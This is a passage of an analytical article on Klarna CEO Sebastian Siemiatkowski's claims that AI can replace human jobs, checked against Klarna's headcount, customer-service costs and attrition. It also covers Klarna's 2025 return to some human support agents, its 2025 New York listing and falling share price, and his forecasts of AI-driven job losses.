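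Klarna had an AI-generated likeness of Siemiatkowski present its third-quarter results that year. He said he did it to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs, according to Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024). He had once joked to Altman that OpenAI should start by replacing chief executives, bankers and lawyers, because nobody would make a fuss, and he now said that he was two of the three. The presentation was weak proof, since reading out results is a small part of running a company.

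He made his strongest claim in a Bloomberg Television interview on 12 December 2024. "AI can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do," he said, adding that the only question was how to apply it. *Klarna’s CEO warns AI is already capable of doing any human job* (Burleigh, 2025) brought the remark to a wider audience the following February.

But that same month he told Yahoo Finance that some jobs were "very clearly not going to be replaced", according to RetailWire's *Klarna Froze Hiring Nearly a Year Ago Thanks to AI* (2024). He had also said in the podcast with Sequoia that language models were much worse than people at writing memorable advertising copy, because their training pushed them towards the average.

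After his Bloomberg remark caused a stir, Siemiatkowski explained it on X in early January 2025. He wrote that AI was "capable of doing all our jobs, my own included", because work is "simply reasoning combined with knowledge/experience" and computers could now reason. *Klarna CEO says he feels ‘gloomy’ because AI is developing so quickly* (Lake, 2025) reports that he found the thought that his own work might become unnecessary "gloomy". Entrepreneur's *‘Not Necessarily Super Excited About This’* quotes his concession that how to combine reasoning and knowledge to replicate people's work was "not yet entirely solved". He compared AI to the human brain, which could have designed rockets centuries before anyone had the knowledge and materials to build one, but he expected AI to take over people's work much faster.

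This qualification turns the claim into a forecast that AI will do all jobs once people have worked out how to use it. The forecast is easier to defend than what Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg, and it was closer to the situation at Klarna, which still had about 3,500 employees and was advertising for engineers.

Klarna was preparing to sell shares during this period. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that it was talking to American banks about a listing, though Siemiatkowski said that month that a listing was probably a few years away. *Klarna readies U.S. IPO with valuation recovering from plunge* (Daly, 2024) reported that Klarna had confidentially submitted a draft registration to the US securities regulator by 13 November. The claim about all jobs came a month later. A company that can grow while its payroll shrinks is worth more to investors. Xataka On's *This Is Klarna’s Sebastian Siemiatkowski*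 noted that some people wondered whether he believed his claims or was trying to attract interest in Klarna. His enthusiasm was probably real, since he had pursued Altman nearly two years before the filing. But the planned share sale gave him a good reason to credit AI for savings that might have had other causes.

### Testing the claim on Klarna's own figures

Klarna made its F-1 public in March 2025. The table uses the filing's headcounts, as reported by Banking Dive, and its service costs, as reported by Fintech Takes. The attrition line and the cost per $1,000 are calculated from those figures and the growth in GMV.

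| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees at year end | 5,527 | 4,352 | 3,422 |
| Headcount if 20% left each year and Klarna replaced nobody | 5,527 | 4,422 | 3,537 |
| Customer service and operations costs | $287 million | $240 million | $203 million |
| Those costs per $1,000 of purchases (approximate) | $3.50 | $2.60 | $1.90 |

The number of employees fell by 21% in each year, and attrition of 20% a year would account for about 95% of the fall over the two years. Siemiatkowski later gave a range of 15–20%, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*, and attrition of 15% would account for about 73%. Both rates are his own estimates, and his repeated statements to reporters that Klarna needed fewer employees may have led more people than usual to leave.

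Klarna shrank without layoffs by not replacing employees who left. AI may help explain how it managed without them, but the AI assistant can't be the direct reason, because it replaced the work of contractors' agents, who were never in the headcount. If AI allowed Klarna to do without 2,100 of its own employees, it must have done so through other uses, such as marketing, legal work, programming and the internal chatbot that answers staff questions about the company.

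The timing of the reduction also fits the claim poorly. Headcount fell as fast in 2023 as in 2024, but Siemiatkowski dates the hiring freeze to September or October 2023, so Klarna must have been cutting jobs or leaving them unfilled well before then. In February 2024, a spokesperson told Fortune that AI did not directly explain the fall in 2023, Hogg reported. A year later, in its F-1, Klarna attributed the reduction over both years to a decision to cut headcount and "drive operational efficiency by leveraging AI", which fits the dates less well than the spokesperson's account.

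Customer service costs are a fairer test of the assistant, because they include what Klarna pays its contractors. They fell by $47 million in 2023, before the launch, and by $37 million in 2024. Fintech Takes took this as a sign that AI had contributed less than Klarna suggested. The argument is good but not conclusive, because the two falls were nearly the same as a percentage (16% and 15%) and savings usually get harder to find after the first round. Klarna had also been using AI on disputes for part of 2023. The $37 million is close to the $40 million that Klarna had predicted, though Klarna had measured that prediction against a budget and not against the previous year's costs. The assistant may well have saved about what Klarna said it would, but the yearly costs alone show no distinct change after its launch.

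Klarna's best reply is that it was doing more business with fewer people. A company that merely stopped replacing people would normally expect work to pile up or service to suffer. The value of purchases made through Klarna (gross merchandise volume) rose by 27% between 2022 and 2024, to $105 billion, and purchases per employee roughly doubled, from about $15 million to $31 million. Revenue per employee, Klarna's preferred measure, rose from 4 million kronor to 7 million in the year to mid-2024.

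Other causes could produce the same figures. A payments company's volume can grow much faster than its workforce because software processes the purchases. Siemiatkowski also admitted that Klarna had hired too fast before 2022, so it could probably have done without many of its employees. Hogg made the same point about technology companies in general and added that falling interest rates were helping Klarna in 2024.

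Between 2022 and 2024, Klarna's sales and marketing spending fell by 16 percentage points as a share of revenue, which is worth about $450 million a year on 2024 revenue of $2.8 billion. Klarna said AI saved it about $10 million a year in marketing, so nearly all of the improvement came from other sources, such as ordinary budget cuts and growing revenue.

Klarna reported in the F-1 that 96% of its employees used generative AI in their work, but Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that only about 200, or 6%, used it for their core work. Wide use alone also does not establish that AI can do employees' work. To separate AI's effect from other causes, an outsider would need to compare teams that adopted it with similar teams that did not, or Klarna with a similar lender that froze hiring without it. Klarna has published no such comparison. Its return to profit in 2024 does not establish AI's effect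 either, because the net profit of $21 million included a $171 million gain from selling Klarna Checkout.

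## Rehiring people, listing in New York and warning about jobs, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, with the listing on hold, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost-cutting in customer service had gone too far. He said Klarna had given cost too much weight, and "what you end up having is lower quality". He wanted to invest in human support and promise customers that "there will be always a human if you want". The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) contains the full interview.

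By then, the hiring drive that made headlines had produced two freelance agents, who logged in remotely "in an Uber type of setup". Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, adds that they could choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, with pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. Siemiatkowski hoped to find more agents among students, people in rural areas and Klarna's keener customers, and eventually to replace the few thousand agents whom contractors supplied. The drive was not rehiring in the usual sense, because Siemiatkowski said none of the people laid off in 2022 had worked in customer service.

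The pilot is not visible in Klarna's staff figures. In its annual report for 2025, Klarna still describes its customer service as outsourced and counts no employees on contracts without guaranteed hours. Klarna tells customers they can ask for a human agent or a callback if the AI assistant can't help. The same year, it launched an "AI CEO Hotline", on which customers can give feedback to an AI modelled on Siemiatkowski.

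In the May interview, Siemiatkowski still expected natural attrition to reduce the workforce from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year, and he thought the pace might pick up as the technology improved. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from the freelance agents, Klarna was still not replacing people who left and was "very much still AI-first".

### Reversal or adjustment?

Ivanova wrote that Siemiatkowski had "reversed himself". On the trade site CX Today, Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service*, likewise called the change "flip-flopping". Eight days later, on the same site, March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, treated it as an adjustment.

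March reported a clarification Siemiatkowski had made on the Big Technology Podcast. He said AI would handle simple requests, such as checking whether a payment had gone through, which it often did better than people, and skilled agents would take the complicated ones. He compared human service to handmade goods, which people came to value more once machines made everything else. In June he told an audience at SXSW London that Klarna would use AI for "boring jobs" and still promise customers a human connection, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*.

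Klarna's staffing fits the second reading, since the company kept shrinking and the assistant kept doing its work. It is also unclear how much the AI was to blame for the "lower quality". Klarna had outsourced more of its operations during the lean years, and Siemiatkowski complained on the podcast about how companies had organised human support, saying that outsourced agents typically had "limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates". In Bloomberg's *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025), an updated version of the interview, he expresses regret only about customer service.

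But he did reverse his public position. In December 2024 he said AI could already do all human jobs, and five months later he was recruiting people for work he thought they did better. By October 2025 he had partly returned to his earlier view. He told Bloomberg Television that AI could handle customers' problems as well as people or better, according to Advisor Perspectives' *AI Jobs Shock Is Coming and Firms Aren’t Ready, Klarna CEO Says* (2025).

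Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents at its launch, 800 in May 2025 and 853 that November, when the company put the savings at about $60 million. That 22% rise was smaller than the growth in active customers, whose number increased by 28% in 2025 alone.

Customer service costs are better evidence. According to Klarna's results filing, *Form 6-K* (2026), customer service and operations cost $51 million in the fourth quarter of 2025, 10% more than a year earlier, while purchases grew by 32%. The cost per $1,000 of purchases fell from about $1.57 to $1.32. The assistant probably accounts for a good part of that drop, though Klarna had easy savings to make. Siemiatkowski admitted that the company had never been especially good at automated phone menus and help pages, and March suggests that this is why other companies have struggled to match its results.

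### The listing and Siemiatkowski's votes

Klarna's shares began trading on the New York Stock Exchange on 10 September 2025. The offer price of $40 valued the company at about $15 billion, a third of its 2021 peak. The shares rose by nearly 15% on the first day (Sweet, 2025, *Klarna made a solid debut on the New York Stock Exchange*).

Investors paid about $1.37 billion for 34.3 million shares. Klarna sold only 5 million of them (Klarna, 2025) and received $169 million after costs. Existing shareholders sold the rest, so the listing raised much more money for them than for the company.

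Siemiatkowski sold no shares. Bloomberg reported that he had borrowed $112 million from the Swedish bank SEB the month before, with shares worth about $980 million as security. The loan gave him cash without reducing his votes. At the mid-November 2026 share price, those shares would be worth about $334 million, still three times the loan.

The listing also gave Siemiatkowski a way to gain votes, which Walther had opposed on the board a year earlier. Klarna already had B shares, which carry ten votes each but no economic rights, and which holders can't transfer, according to Payment Expert (2025). In its prospectus, Klarna (2025) said it might issue C shares in the five years after the listing, but only to Siemiatkowski and people or entities connected with him. Each C share carries ten votes but only half an ordinary share's right to dividends. Together, C shares can't carry more than 15%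 of the votes that existed just before the offering.

This protects his influence but doesn't give him outright control, since other shareholders could still outvote him. He held 7.5% of the ordinary shares at the end of September 2025, according to PortfolioSavvy (2025). The C shares would let him keep substantial voting power if Klarna issued more stock and diluted his stake.

### A falling share price

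On 16 November 2026 the shares closed at $13.63, 66% below the offer price. Bloomberg's *Klarna's Post-IPO Lockup Period Expires for Early Investors* (2026) had already put the loss of market value at almost two-thirds in March, when 335 million shares, 90% of the total, became free to trade. Based on the total number of shares implied by those figures, Klarna was worth about $5.1 billion in mid-November, less than its $6.7 billion valuation in July 2022.

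Klarna's quarterly revenue passed $1 billion for the first time in the fourth quarter of 2025 and was about $1.01 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Profit was less steady. Klarna reported that adjusted operating profit more than tripled to $91 million in the second quarter of 2026, but it was only $21 million in the third, according to Dagens PS's *Klarna-chefen oroas inte av honungsfällorna* (2026).

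Savings from AI may matter less to investors than Siemiatkowski's remarks suggest. In the fourth quarter of 2025 Klarna set aside $250 million for credit losses, $94 million more than a year earlier, largely because it was making more of the longer loans. Its entire budget for customer service and operations was $51 million. Even if AI had eliminated that cost, the saving would have covered only about half of the $94 million increase.

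In August 2026 Klarna lowered its outlook and announced that its finance chief, Niclas Neglén, and its marketing chief, David Sandström, would leave. Pizzolato (2026) reported in *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook* that the shares plunged. Klarna wanted a finance chief based in the United States and chose Chris Koegel of Robinhood, an American online broker. Koegel is due to start at the new year, according to Ploog (2026) in *Klarna byter finanschef*.

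Siemiatkowski told the Swedish news agency TT in November that Klarna was doing well and that he hoped the market would see it. Stricter European rules on credit checks now cover short loans and require Klarna to collect more information about its customers. He welcomed high standards for lenders but doubted that long questionnaires do much to prevent excessive debt, because the people most at risk are quite motivated to fill them in.

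### Fewer employees, on higher pay

Klarna had 2,795 employees at the end of 2025, 18% fewer than a year earlier. It also had 354 consultants. During the year 740 people left, but headcount fell by less than that, so between about 110 and 170 people must have joined (the annual report has two slightly different figures for the start of the year). Klarna therefore replaced roughly one in five of those who left, despite its policy of not replacing people.

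Siemiatkowski often describes a steeper fall. In October 2025 he said that Klarna had gone from 7,400 employees to about 3,000, and others have repeated a figure of more than 7,000 for 2022. Klarna's F-1 lists 5,527 employees at the end of 2022. The figures are compatible, because the larger one probably dates from before the first layoffs. FinTech Futures' *BNPL giant Klarna to cut 10% of workforce amid "tumultuous year"* (2022) found nearly 7,000 Klarna employees on LinkedIn in May 2022. The larger figure may also include consultants, who would have added 12% to the headcount at the end of 2024.

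Klarna's workforce shrank by about 60% measured from 7,400 employees and by 49% measured from 5,527. Klarna uses the 49% figure in its own results. The starting point matters when crediting AI for the reduction, because almost all of the fall from 7,400 to 5,527 happened before ChatGPT came out.

Revenue per employee reached $1.24 million in 2025, 3.6 times the figure for 2022. Halving the headcount roughly doubled it, and revenue growth accounts for the rest. But Klarna spent 44% more on technology and product development in the fourth quarter than a year earlier, which it attributed to investment in engineering capacity and its core systems.

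Siemiatkowski had promised in 2023 to share the savings with employees who stayed, and average pay rose. Klarna reported in November 2025 that its average cost per employee had risen 61%, from $126,000 in 2022 to $203,000. Multiplying these figures by the year-end headcounts suggests that the total pay bill fell by only about a fifth while the number of employees halved. Some of the rise must come from a change in the mix of jobs, because engineers now make up a larger share of the staff. In 2025 Klarna's highest-paid person received 467 times as much as its median employee.

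The reduction has affected young people more. The number of employees aged 30 or under fell by 39% in 2025, from 775 to 474, compared with 13% for those aged 31 to 50. Part of the drop comes from employees turning 31, but new recruits would normally take their place. Shrinking by attrition avoids laying off current employees but leaves fewer openings for people starting out.

Klarna had no collective agreement with unions in 2022, but by the end of 2025 it had agreements in Sweden and four other European countries, covering 52% of its employees.

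### Warnings about jobs

In June 2025 Siemiatkowski told the Times Tech Podcast that AI would hit white-collar jobs and that such losses usually lead to "at least a recession in the short term". He didn't see how to avoid one. *Klarna CEO predicts AI-driven job displacement will cause a recession* (Hogg, 2025) also reports that he conceded economic forecasts are "like horoscopes". His evidence was Klarna's experience and the number of chief executives who had called to ask how to become more efficient. Such calls indicate what companies hope to do but not how many jobs they will manage to cut.

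The forecast is awkward for a lender. Siemiatkowski said on the same podcast that Klarna's credit losses would rise substantially only if people lost their jobs. He thought small debts, about £100 per customer, would limit the harm. He again compared them with credit card debts, which he put at £5,000, but Hogg puts the typical British figure closer to £1,800.

In October he told Bloomberg Television that many of his "tech bros" were not being frank enough about jobs, and he predicted "a massive shift" in knowledge work well beyond banking. He said new jobs would come, but too late for the translators in Brussels, an example he had been using since 2024. But Fore (2025), in *AI enabled Klarna to halve its workforce*, names Ford's Jim Farley and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, among a growing number of leaders who were already raising the alarm.

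Siemiatkowski expected AI to transform banking, but he also said that Klarna did not yet use much of it in deciding whom to lend to, the most important decision the bank makes. He presumably meant generative AI, since software has long made those decisions within seconds.

On the 20VC podcast in February 2026, Siemiatkowski said he was "more in Dario's camp", referring to Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reports that he expected Klarna to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, as about 20% left each year.

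Klarna could still hire many people under that forecast. The table starts from his round figure of 3,000 and uses an assumed departure rate of 20% a year.

| Start of year | If Klarna replaces nobody | If Klarna replaces half of those who leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2027 | 2,400 | 2,700 |
| 2028 | 1,920 | 2,430 |
| 2029 | 1,536 | 2,187 |
| 2030 | 1,229 | 1,968 |

Klarna would fall below 2,000 employees within two years if it replaced nobody who left, and by 2030 even if it replaced half of them. In 2025 it replaced only about a fifth, so a headcount just under 2,000 in 2030 would mean it had started shrinking more slowly. This is odd, because Siemiatkowski based the forecast on "the acceleration of AI". He may only have been cautious, since "fewer than 2,000" could also mean 1,200.

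He also thought AI might lead to "a golden age of humanity", in which machines did more of the work and people had a richer society and more time to enjoy it. He exempted from replacement the people at Klarna who deal with large partners, such as Nike in Portland and Shein in China. He said a human connection would remain "vital" in that work.

That fits poorly with his claim that AI could do every job, but he knows this kind of work well. During the pandemic in 2020, he made 1,000 sales calls to American retail executives, many at night after his children's dinner, and by the end of the year Klarna had deals with about half the country's 100 largest chains. Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future* reports that Klarna concluded "nothing beats the CEO sales pitch".

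His policy suggestions became vaguer. In 2024 he had asked governments to support people who lost work to AI. In October 2025 he said that "society will have to figure out what are we going to do", but proposed nothing himself. Within Klarna he responded with attrition and higher pay, which do little for translators in Brussels or anyone Klarna no longer hires.

Siemiatkowski also has a financial interest in AI. He holds stakes in OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity through the investment company Flat Capital. A warning that AI will soon replace office workers also implies that such companies' products are capable. This doesn't make the warning insincere, and he could have protected those investments more easily by playing down the harm, as he accuses others of doing.

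He appears to have made his latest forecast about jobs on the February podcast. In an interview with TT on 17 November 2026, the closest he came to discussing AI was saying that the autumn's turbulence in AI-related technology shares had no direct effect on fintech shares like Klarna's.
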